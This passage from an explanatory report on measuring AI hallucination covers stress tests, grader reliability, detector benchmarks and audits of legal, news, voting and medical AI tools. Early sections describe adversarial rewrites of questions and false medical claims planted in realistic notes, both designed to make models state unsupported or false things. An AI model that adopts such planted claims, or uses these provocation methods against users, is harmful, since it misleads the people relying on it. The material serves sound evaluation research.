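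The main experiment used 500 questions on ten topics and a small target model, Mistral-7B. Lee and colleagues ran each question twice, once to provoke claims that the source didn't support and once to provoke errors of interpretation or reasoning. Average scores rose from 25 to 82 for unsupported claims and from 29 to 79 for errors of interpretation or reasoning. A separate AI-assisted check found at least one unsupported claim in 577 of the 1,000 final answers.

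Some of that rise comes from keeping the worst result. If a model hallucinates on 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one hallucination in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, even if the editor's changes don't make hallucination more likely.

Some rewrites also made the question unfair. An expert examined 50 rewrites and found problems in 15 (30%). Seven could no longer be answered from the source, and eight could be answered but also asked for information that the source didn't contain. One of these asked how to use the oil and butter in a recipe that didn't specify the type of either. A model could still pass by saying that the source didn't give the information, because the judge had instructions to score that response zero. But it would have less reason to do so when the editor had also deleted the instruction to rely on the source, one of the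 editor's most common changes.

Unfair questions don't explain all the failures. Of 219 rewrites that passed stricter AI-assisted checks, 89 (41%) still led to an answer with an unsupported claim, compared with 58% of the full set of 1,000.

To see whether the stress tests work on other models, Lee and colleagues gave 200 of the rewrites aimed at Mistral-7B to four other models, including GPT-4o-mini. The number of prompts scoring at least 80 was similar on all five models, ranging from 107 on Mistral-7B to 114, but the models failed on different prompts. The rank correlations between their scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.19, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty. Only 20 prompts scored at least 80 on all five models, compared with about 11 expected by chance.

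Run-to-run variation probably accounts for some of this disagreement. Even so, developers can use borrowed prompts to compare models roughly, but they need new prompts to find a particular model's weak points.

### Pressure and ordinary use

Lee and colleagues warn that their scores measure vulnerability under controlled pressure, not how often a model hallucinates in ordinary use. The same caution applies to the medical cases. The review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* classes Omar's study as not mimicking real-world use, because the researchers deliberately misrepresented the cases.

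A false detail can enter a medical record through a typing error, a misheard symptom or a line copied from an old note, according to Medical Economics. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a February 2026 follow-up that came closer to such cases by placing false medical claims in realistic hospital notes and social-media posts. The researchers tested nine models with more than a million prompts and again found that models can repeat the claims.

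Even a test with more realistic notes wouldn't measure how many real notes contain a false detail, which is part of the use profile. If one note in 50 did, GPT-4o, at its 53% rate, would adopt a false detail from about 1% of all notes, or about 0.5% with the warning. If one in five did, the figures would be about 11% and 5%.

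## Studies that check the graders and the definitions

Most hallucination rates depend on a grader's judgement, so they can be wrong even when the questions are good. A few tests, such as Roig's, need no such judgement because a program looks up the right answer.

### Agreement between people

Researchers usually check an automatic grader against human labels, which are only useful if the people labelling agree with each other. In Fan and colleagues' check, two postgraduate students picked out the claims in ten answers to research questions and compared each claim with its source. The work took about ten hours, and 120 claims appeared on both lists. The students agreed 93.5% of the time on whether the reference was right and 92.5% of the time, as noted earlier, on whether the source supported the claim.

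Some disagreements were mistakes, as when one student overlooked a detail of a citation. Most disagreements about support arose because one student wanted the claim's specific wording to appear in the source, while the other accepted a claim if the source clearly supported the idea. Neither was wrong, because the definition of support didn't specify which standard to use.

A percentage of agreement is also hard to interpret without knowing how often each verdict occurs. Suppose each student had rejected 90% of claims at random. They would have agreed on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

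kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

The students agreed on 92.5% of the claims, and chance agreement was 82%, so kappa is 0.58, which is moderate. If each student had rejected half the claims, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 92.5% would have given a high kappa of 0.85. Fan and colleagues don't report kappa. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of hallucination detection, reports a kappa of 0.80 for its annotators.

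### What ten answers can show

Fan and colleagues' automatic grader matched the students' consensus on 97.0% of references. Its agreement on whether claims were supported was 87.9%, with a margin of error of about six points if the 120 claims were independent. But claims from one answer share a subject and often a source, so the grader may get several wrong for the same reason. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between claims in the same answer would widen the margin to more than eight points.

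The sample is large enough to show that the grader's judgements usually match people's on research questions. It is weak evidence that this grader is better than SAFE, the search-based grader described earlier, because SAFE matched the students on 81.8% of judgements about support, a difference of about seven claims. The graders' sources could plausibly explain the difference, since SAFE uses only search extracts, whereas Fan and colleagues' grader can use whole papers.

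An agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader is too strict or too lenient. If 12.1% of the grader's verdicts are wrong, the true hallucination rate could be up to 12.1 points higher or lower than the reported one. Claude Opus 4.5's true rate on research questions could then be about 18% to 42% with web search (reported as 29.6%) and about 72% to 96% without it (reported as 84.0%). Search would still lower the rate by at least 30 points. Grader error alone could account for smaller differences, such as the 4.7-point rise in GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions between low and medium reasoning effort.

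The grader's known mistakes include both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. It rejected a real physics paper because the citation ended at page 644 instead of 645. In a legal answer, it accepted a claim that a court opinion about the trade mark "Fish-Fri" set out a general rule on puns, although a human annotator couldn't find that rule in the opinion.

The legal example comes from a second check, in which one annotator reviewed 100 randomly chosen verdicts and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on support. The annotator saw the grader's decision before judging whether it was right, which may have encouraged agreement. Fan and colleagues report no similar checks for medicine or programming.

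### Worse graders

Some widely used graders do much worse. *The Illusion of Progress* compared human labels with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE produced few false alarms but missed many errors, because a wrong answer can share most of its words with the reference. For example, "She was born in Leeds in 1905" shares six of its seven words with "She was born in Leeds in 1950". A language model used as a grader matched the human labels much better than ROUGE did.

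*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) found that hallucination metrics correlated weakly or not at all with each other. One metric did well on the HaluEval test set but worse than chance on another, Begin. A second metric scored high on parts of Begin by labelling nearly every example a hallucination, a strategy that is right 90% of the time if 90% of the examples are hallucinations.

### A score belongs to a detector and a benchmark

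Reversals like these are the subject of *Mycelium*, the October 2026 meta-study by Belikova and Rykov. They study *detectors*, which are programs that flag hallucinations. An automatic grader is a detector that a tester uses to score a model. In slightly simplified notation, the score of a detector *d* on a benchmark *B* is

*S*(*d*; *B*) = average over the examples in *B* of *μ*(Π(*d*(*x*, *y*, *E*)), *ℓ*)

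The detector reads an input *x*, an output *y* and the evidence *E*. The step Π converts its verdict into the benchmark's format, for example by turning a score between 0 and 1 into yes or no. The metric *μ* then compares the result with the benchmark's label *ℓ*. The benchmark supplies most of these parts, so a detector's accuracy can change from one benchmark to another, as a model's hallucination rate can.

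Belikova and Rykov classify benchmarks along three axes. One is *provenance*, or where the errors come from. Natural errors are ones models make in an ordinary task. Models also make semi-natural errors, but the benchmark's designers provoke them, as in PsiloQA, which withholds the text needed to answer the question. Synthetic errors are planted by the designers, as in HADES, which alters existing text. Planting may leave traces that a detector can pick up, so a high score on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones.

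*Typology* is the set of error types that the labels distinguish. Many benchmarks use only "hallucinated" and "not hallucinated". RAGTruth, which tests answers based on retrieved documents, separates contradictions of the source from unsupported additions, and obvious cases from subtle ones. FaithBench has a label for benign hallucinations. If a detector catches contradictions but misses additions, readers can see this from results broken down by RAGTruth's labels, whereas with yes-or-no labels they would see only a lower score.

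*Granularity* is the unit that annotators mark, such as a whole response, a claim or a *span* (a stretch of text). Even when the unit is a claim, the way a grader splits a sentence affects the rate. If only the year is wrong in the earlier invented sentence, "Ada Brown, a chemist, was born in Leeds in 1950", a grader that splits the sentence into three claims finds one in three false, while a grader that keeps "born in Leeds in 1950" together finds one in two false.

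### One prediction, several scores

Marking spans of text causes the most problems. Belikova and Rykov give an example in which one prediction's score ranges from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks characters, words, named entities or sentences, each with its usual metric.

The choice of metric matters even when the unit is fixed. Suppose an answer says a bridge "opened in 1932" and the year is wrong. An annotator marks all three words, and a detector marks only "1932". The detector has found the error, but its score depends on how the metric counts a partial match.

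| Metric | What it rewards | Score in the bridge example | Average in Belikova and Rykov's nested cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact span F1 | Identical boundaries | 0 | 0.032 |
| Character IoU | Characters both marked, divided by characters either marked | 0.29 | 0.503 |
| Character F1 | A balance of precision and recall over characters | 0.44 | 0.605 |
| Span Coverage F1 | A prediction that lies inside the marked span | 1 | 1.000 |

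The last column comes from an experiment on Mu-SHROOM, a benchmark in which several people marked the hallucinated spans in the same answers. Belikova and Rykov treated each person's marks as a detector's prediction and scored them against the others'. The column covers 376 cases in which one person's marks lay inside the combined marks of the others.

The detectors in this experiment were all people. Across all the examples, they averaged only 0.288 on exact matching when the reference was what most of the others had marked, so a detector that scores 0.25 may be nearly as good as a person. When the reference was everything that any of the others had marked, the exact matching average fell to 0.071, but Span Coverage F1 rose from 0.410 to 0.750.

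Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1 and show how to cheat it. Marking one character inside each hallucination covers about 3% of the hallucinated text but gets a perfect score. They recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 alongside a metric that measures overlap.

### When the experts joined late

Norman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used a main score that turned out not to measure hallucination. They put together 64 questions on voting and medicine. A political consultant with a doctorate in political science helped write the voting questions and supplied the answers. The researchers wrote the medical questions themselves from public sources, and a physician answered them. One medical question asked whether joint pain, morning stiffness and swollen fingers meant psoriatic arthritis.

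GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, answered the same questions. A program then computed 12 metrics for the experts' answers and the model's. These are the averages for two of them:

| Answers | Density of factual claims | References to evidence | Claims minus references |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voting, expert | 10.71 | 1.54 | 9.2 |
| Voting, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.60 | 0.57 | 11.0 |
| Medicine, physician | 14.93 | 0.00 | 14.9 |
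| Medicine, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.97 | 1.78 | 3.2 |

For voting, the last column matches the published "total hallucination score". By that measure the physician hallucinated far more than the model, which Norman and colleagues say "cannot be true". The physician explained that doctors don't cite sources when they talk to patients, and answered "med school" when the researchers pressed him to name one.

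As part of their wider case for repeatable and open tests, Norman and colleagues conclude that experts must take part from the start, or the test will penalise expert answers and reward answers that merely look well sourced. Earlier advice would probably have helped, since the physician could have warned them that he wouldn't cite anything. But the score would still have been unsound, because it counts claims and references without checking whether any claim is true. The comparison with voting also provides little evidence about when experts should join, because the law fixes the answer to a question about voter registration, while a few symptoms often fit several diagnoses.

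One of the 12 metrics also conflicts with Norman and colleagues' definition, under which a suitably qualified statement is not a hallucination. The metric counts speculative language as a warning sign, so even a careful "It's possible you have..." counts against an answer. The physician averaged 5.25 on this metric and the model averaged 0.71. Four other metrics were zero for every set of answers, probably because they measure signs of fiction, such as a disclaimer that a story is invented.

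The researchers found all this because they scored the experts' answers as well as the model's. Any tester can do the same with little extra work. If a grader finds many hallucinations in answers known to be good, its verdicts on a model are weak evidence.

### The same prompts, labels and metric for every detector

Studies of hallucination detectors have used different models, prompts, datasets and settings, so a higher score may have little to do with the detector. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that removes these differences. It runs 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same prompts, model responses and labels for every detector.

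The metric is AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives 50%. The table shows five of the detectors.

| Detector | What it uses | Question answering, Llama 3.1 8B | Tool use, Llama 3.1 8B | Multilingual, Llama 3.1 8B | Question answering, Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
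| PRISM | The model's internal activity | 82.0% | 87.5% | 61.4% | 74.1% |
| SAPLMA | The model's internal activity | 81.0% | 93.2% | 68.2% | 76.0% |
| SEP | The model's internal activity | 81.0% | 87.8% | 69.8% | 65.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT (BERTScore version) | Agreement between repeated answers | 72.9% | 78.8% | 73.8% | 71.2% |
| Self-evaluation | The model's verdict on its own answer | 71.6% | 62.9% | 50.5% | 68.5% |

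With Llama 3.1 8B, a different detector did best in each of the three tasks. PRISM was the best of the 16 detectors on question answering, but on the multilingual test it was only about 11 points better than guessing. Performance can also depend on which model wrote the answers. SEP scored 15 points lower on the same kind of question when the answers came from the smaller Llama, although SelfCheckGPT's score hardly changed.

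Standardisation therefore didn't produce one best detector. Li and colleagues list the inconsistent settings used in older studies but didn't rerun those studies, so it remains unknown how much of the disagreement between them came from the settings. The labels are also a weakness because they came from GPT-4o-mini rather than a person, so a detector that makes the same mistakes is scored as correct. Using the same labels for every detector makes the comparison consistent, but any error in them affects all the results.

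### Correcting a rate for grader error

If a tester knows how often a grader errs in each direction, simple algebra can correct the hallucination rate. *Sensitivity* is the share of real hallucinations that the grader flags. *Specificity* is the share of sound claims that it passes. If the true hallucination rate is *r*, the grader flags

observed rate = *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity)

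The first product is the hallucinations it catches, and the second is its false alarms. Collecting the terms in *r* gives

observed rate = *r* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for *r* gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of a system's claims, the true hallucination rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05/0.80, or 6.25%. At that rate, 100 of 1,600 claims are hallucinations, and the grader catches 85 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 1,500 claims, which is 75. The total is 160 flags, or 10% of all claims, and nearly half of the flags are false alarms.

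The same grader would flag 5% of a flawless system's claims. It overstates hallucination rates below 25% and understates those above. It also makes systems look more alike than they are. It would report 15% for a system with a true rate of 12.5% and 10% for one with a true rate of 6.25%, so the second system would appear to hallucinate only a third less often when it actually hallucinates half as often.

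Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI graders. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a margin of error that accounts for uncertainty about the grader. Its formula estimates accuracy rather than hallucination, so what it calls sensitivity is called specificity in this report, and vice versa.

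That margin can be wide. Suppose the tester estimated the grader's sensitivity from 100 known hallucinations and its specificity from 100 known sound claims. The corrected rate of 6.25% would then have a 95% margin of about 5.4 percentage points, even with 1,600 test claims. Most of this margin comes from uncertainty about the specificity, because false alarms on sound claims have a large effect when hallucinations are rare. Checking 1,000 sound claims instead of 100 would cut the margin to about 2.5 points.

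*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a different task. GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments from reviews of the same scientific paper made a similar point. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To calculate the margin of error, the researchers resampled whole papers instead of single pairs, because pairs from one paper aren't independent. The same method should be used for Fan and colleagues' ten answers. The correction assumes that GPT-5.4 was equally accurate across all 65,704 pairs in the study.

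### When the grader's accuracy changes with the conditions

That assumption is risky in a test of susceptibility, because a change of conditions can affect the grader too, as in the earlier example of English and Swahili answers. Suppose a system's true hallucination rate is 6.25% on both short and long documents, but the grader finds it harder to locate the evidence in long ones. Its specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90, while its sensitivity stays at 0.85. The grader then flags 14.7% of claims on long documents, compared with 10% on short ones. A tester who corrects the 14.7% using the specificity measured on short documents will estimate a hallucination rate of 12.1%. The grader's lower specificity therefore makes the system appear to hallucinate almost twice as often on long documents.

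Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the correction still works when the true hallucination rate differs between the test and the sample used to check the grader. It fails only if the grader's error rate on hallucinations or on sound claims differs between the two.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which grading errors reversed the ranking of two models on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind. The grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect grader, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

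Correcting each model's results with the grader's sensitivity and specificity for that model removed most of the bias. But the grader was so poor on Gemma's answers that the 95% interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to be useful. A method that relies more on the human labels put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, which is the right direction but about three times the true lead.

This is an extreme case, since the grader in the worked example would score 0.80 on that scale. But Fiedler also found a problem in mathematics, where the same grader scored 0.40 and 0.52 for the two models, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The models were almost exactly equal in accuracy, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

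Having people check a sample from each condition solves the problem if the grader is reasonably good. The tester draws claims at random from each condition, and people label them without seeing the grader's verdict or, where possible, the condition. The tester then uses the labels to work out the grader's sensitivity and specificity in each condition, and corrects that condition's rate with those values. In the long-document example, the corrected rate is (0.147 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.85 + 0.90 − 1), or about 6.25% again, so the false increase disappears.

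When hallucinations are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to estimate the grader's sensitivity well. At a true rate of 6.25%, a sample of 200 claims would contain only 12 or 13. The tester can instead sample flagged and passed claims separately. The true rate is then the share of claims flagged times the proportion of flags that people confirm, plus the share passed times the proportion of passed claims in which people find a hallucination. These proportions change with the hallucination rate, so the tester must measure them again in each condition, even if the grader hasn't changed.

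At the pace of Fan and colleagues' students, checking 200 claims in each of four conditions would take about 67 hours. A tester without that much time should at least check some flagged claims in every condition, because that is where most of the grader's errors were in the worked example. It wrongly flagged 75 claims and missed 15 hallucinations.

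## Audits and case reports of systems in use

The tests described so far mostly ran under conditions the testers chose. An audit of a product leaves most conditions as the company set them, including hidden instructions, search tools and safeguards. The results are closer to what customers get, but the auditor has less control because the company can change the product during a test without telling anyone.

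### Legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters both sell AI tools that retrieve cases and statutes before answering a lawyer's question. LexisNexis guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations, and Thomson Reuters claimed that retrieval avoided hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford University tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't adjust the definition of an error after seeing the results.

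The team put 202 questions to each tool and graded the answers by hand. Some were ordinary research questions, some concerned a particular state or a recent change in the law, and some had a false premise, such as why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the Supreme Court's same-sex marriage case, when she had joined the majority. The team counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it, so the definition covers both factuality and faithfulness. They counted refusals and correct answers without a valid source as incomplete.

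The legal research tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters product, had the highest rate. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43%, so retrieval reduced hallucinations but did not eliminate them.

Two of the tools, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions but differed in how often their responses were incomplete. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, which leaves about 18% incomplete, while Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to more than 60%. Excluding incomplete responses, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 21% of its answers and Ask Practical Law AI in more than 40%.

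The first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI but not the Westlaw tool, because Thomson Reuters had not given the researchers access to it. The company objected that they had tested the wrong product, then gave them access to the Westlaw tool, which hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

Magesh and Surani's team ran the tests in 2024, and the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published the paper in 2025. The hallucination rates are now mainly of historical interest, since the companies have had more than two years to replace the underlying models. The evaluation company Vals AI compared legal research tools again in October 2025, but neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part, so the results don't show whether their tools have improved.

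### News assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger audit with the BBC and reported it in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In the audit, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not choose them to trick the assistants.

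The broadcasters collected the answers in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025, starting a new chat for each question. In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a point of view that the source doesn't contain). An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader.

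| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The 45% widely repeated in news reports is the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind, not a hallucination rate. Only 20% of answers had a significant problem with accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations. In more than half of the faulty answers, the journalists' only serious complaints were about something else, such as missing links or a one-sided account. The ranking of the assistants also depends on which problems are counted. Gemini had twice as many faulty answers as Copilot, but all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in between 18% and 22% of their answers.

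Many of the inaccuracies were outdated facts. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope weeks after Leo XIV succeeded him, and Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. In a response to the BBC, Copilot also described a bird flu vaccine trial as "underway in Oxford", citing an article from 2006. Other answers contained fabrications. Perplexity made up two quotations about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors and altered a third.

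Each question to the assistants began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few people would type this, and it may have made the assistants more likely to credit a broadcaster with claims they had found elsewhere. Many of the broadcasters also normally block AI companies from reading their websites but lifted the blocks for the test, which gave the assistants better access to reliable reporting than they usually have.

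The share of answers with a significant issue other than sourcing ranged from 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup to 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?". Including more questions like the second would have raised the overall rate.

The only comparison over time comes from the BBC, which had tested the same four assistants in December 2024. Among the answers the BBC collected, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in the second round. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, the margin of error on that fall is about eight points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But part of the improvement may come from easier questions. The organisers of the second round had to settle the questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which assistants handle badly. The BBC also switched from paid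 versions of three assistants to free versions of all four, which may have made the improvement look smaller. The share of answers with significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which is within the margin of error.

The broadcasters have a stake in the outcome, since they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the assistants' names helps prevent journalists from favouring one assistant over another, but it doesn't stop them from being strict with all of them.

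The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. This is difficult because a journalist has to read every answer and check it against its sources.

### The same questions every day

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has started a smaller project that runs continuously. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes how the charity's staff ask leading chatbots the same questions every day, record the responses and judge them on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Only factuality is mainly about hallucination. Transparency includes citing good sources, and civic responsibility includes balance.

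Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results, which cover ten weeks in 2026. Full Fact's team hand-graded chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, on subjects from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact refers to "several" chatbots, and the trade site Disrupts counts five in *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*.

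Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. The most common weaknesses were ordinary errors: chatbots gave old figures or policies as current, and several presented a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. Chatbots were also clearly inconsistent in a few cases. An answer could be wrong one day and right the next, and one chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer.

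An audit that asks each question once can't detect whether a chatbot gets the same questions wrong every time or only on some days. Suppose one chatbot always gets the same two questions out of ten wrong, and another gets all ten wrong on one day in five. Both have an average error rate of 20%. A user of the first could learn which subjects to avoid, but a user of the second could check an answer on Monday, find it correct, and get a wrong answer to the same question on Tuesday.

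Ten weeks of daily answers to 22 questions gives about 1,540 answers per chatbot, all on the same 22 subjects. These answers can show how stable a chatbot is on those subjects, but not how often it would be wrong about British public life in general. A tester outside the company also cannot easily tell why an answer changed. The model's wording may have varied by chance, the search may have returned different pages, or the company may have updated the product between tests.

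Full Fact had earlier tested chatbots on false claims and faked images already circulating online. Full Fact (2026) reports that several models gave misinformation about them both before and after it published its fact checks. Publishing a correction online is evidently not enough, because the chatbot also has to find it and rely on it.

### Voting questions

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about voting logistics. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), 14% of the answers given in October were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%, so the overall rate is a poor estimate for almost any single chatbot.

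Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the public website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers about elections.

The developer interface, or API, lets a program send text to a model and receive its reply. Researchers like it because they can send thousands of questions automatically and, often, keep the model version constant. The public website adds the company's standing instructions, may search the web without being asked, and may direct a question about polling places to an official source. Without search, a model has to answer a question about this year's registration deadline from training data that may predate the deadline.

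The developer interface and the website or app can be different systems under the same name, so the right one to test depends on what the tester wants to know. A county that plans to build a voting assistant on the developer interface should test that interface, although it would add its own instructions and documents. A newspaper that wants to warn readers about Claude should test the website or the app.

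The nonprofit's check on the website weakens Anthropic's objection, because missing safeguards can't explain errors that also occur with the safeguards in place. A stronger check would send the same questions through both routes on the same days and have people grade the answers without knowing which route produced them. Whether the objection holds also affects the headline average, which would fall from 14% to about 11% without Claude, again assuming equal numbers of answers.

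For the AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), election officials and other experts rated 130 responses that researchers had collected through developer interfaces using 26 prompts. Most raters judged about half of the responses inaccurate, according to Proof News' report of the same title. In one response, Meta's Llama 2 stated that Californians could vote by text message. Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the public didn't use the model through developer interfaces. The objection is fair for Meta's own chatbot, but other companies could build products on Llama 2, and their users could have received the same answer.

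Testing the public product avoids this objection but makes the test harder to repeat. The States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers as voters would see them, under three account conditions. The first round, in September and October 2025, collected 497 responses. States United reports that around 2 February 2026 Google began replacing its written summaries with lists of links, more often for election questions than for others. A list of links contains few statements that could be false, so the hallucination rate would fall, but so would the number of questions answered.

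When the researchers asked Google's AI why its output had changed, it mentioned accuracy and making search more profitable. That explanation may itself be a hallucination, because a chatbot usually has no inside information about its maker's decisions.

ChatGPT also changed during the election season. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now included official data, compiled by Democracy Works, on registration, deadlines and polling places. A tester who asked about deadlines throughout October may therefore have tested two versions of the product. A test through the developer interface would probably have missed the feature because it belongs to ChatGPT.

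### Notes of medical consultations

Doctors increasingly use AI to turn recorded consultations into written notes. Because the task is document-based, a clinician can check each sentence of a note against the transcript. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs...*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) organised such a check. Some of them worked for Tortus, which makes note-writing software.

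Clinicians read 450 notes with 12,999 sentences and found that about 191 sentences (1.47%) contained something the transcript didn't support. They classed 44% of these errors as major, meaning they could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

The notes also omitted relevant information from 3.45% of the roughly 49,600 sentences in the transcripts. Only about 17% of these omissions were major, but they still outnumbered major hallucinations by about 286 to 84. A hospital that measured only hallucinations would overlook most of the serious errors. It might even make the notes worse by favouring shorter ones, which leave less room for hallucinations but are more likely to omit details such as an allergy.

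The notes came from 18 experimental set-ups with different prompts and procedures. The averages therefore mix better and worse versions of a product that was still under development, not in routine use.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The studies counted different things, so these figures are not evidence that AI is more reliable in medicine than in law, or in law than in news.

| Audit | Unit | What counts as an error | Rate |
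| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asgari and colleagues, medical notes | Sentence | Content that the transcript doesn't support | 1.47% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, voting | Answer | Wrong or outdated information | 14% |
| Magesh and Surani, legal tools | Answer | A wrong statement or a citation that doesn't support it | 17% to 33% |
| EBU, news, accuracy only | Answer | A misleading inaccuracy or misquotation | 20% |
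| EBU, news, all criteria | Answer | Any significant fault, including poor sourcing or missing context | 45% |

The unit alone can reverse the order. The medical notes averaged about 29 sentences each. If the hallucinated sentences fell at random, the share of notes with at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹, or about 35%. Counted by document, the study with the lowest rate in the table would have a higher rate than any of the legal tools. (The true share would be lower if errors tended to cluster in a few bad notes.)

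The definition of an error matters as much. In a study published in May 2026, Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% of the same answers contained a factual error. Much of the gap between the 90% and the nonprofit's 14% comes from what each group counted, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

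The EBU, Full Fact and Forum AI audits count the widest range of faults, including bias and missing links, which can occur in an answer with no false statements. Audits of answers about voting also tend to count faults other than hallucination. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, covers 2,400 responses from six models about voting in ten American states. To score well on accuracy and timeliness, an answer must be clear, complete and up to date, so a true but partial answer can lose marks. In the 2024 test, Claude's description of fraud allegations in Georgia as "a complex political issue" counted as misleading because it didn't mention that official reviews had upheld the result, a serious omission in an answer to a voter but not an invented fact.

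Outdated facts are harder to classify. An old registration deadline presented as current is a hallucination in the ordinary sense. Like the outdated Olympics answer described earlier, however, it may not be one under Fan and colleagues' narrower definition. The nonprofit's 14% figure would be lower under that definition, but we can't tell by how much without separate counts of wrong and outdated answers.

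Even if audits used the same unit and definition, their questions would differ in difficulty. The EBU used popular searches, while Magesh and Surani's team deliberately included false premises. Comparisons between products are sounder within a single audit, because the same graders assess every product on the same questions.

### Invented citations in court filings

Court records document some errors that reached a judge. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case about an injury on a flight, two lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and received the answer that it was. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

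The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions from around the world that deal with material invented by AI. It had more than 500 entries before the end of 2025, involving both lawyers and people who represent themselves.

These records show that hallucinations cause harm outside the laboratory. Invented citations have damaged clients' cases, made opponents pay lawyers to search for decisions that don't exist, and wasted judges' time. Warnings don't fully solve the problem, since lawyers kept citing invented decisions long after *Mata* was widely reported.

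Records of court filings with invented citations don't show how often AI-assisted filings contain them, because nobody knows the total number of AI-assisted filings. Most courts don't require people to disclose that they used AI. If the records listed 1,000 filings with invented citations, the rate would be 0.5% if people had used AI to help write 200,000 filings over the same period, but 0.01% if they had used it for 10 million.

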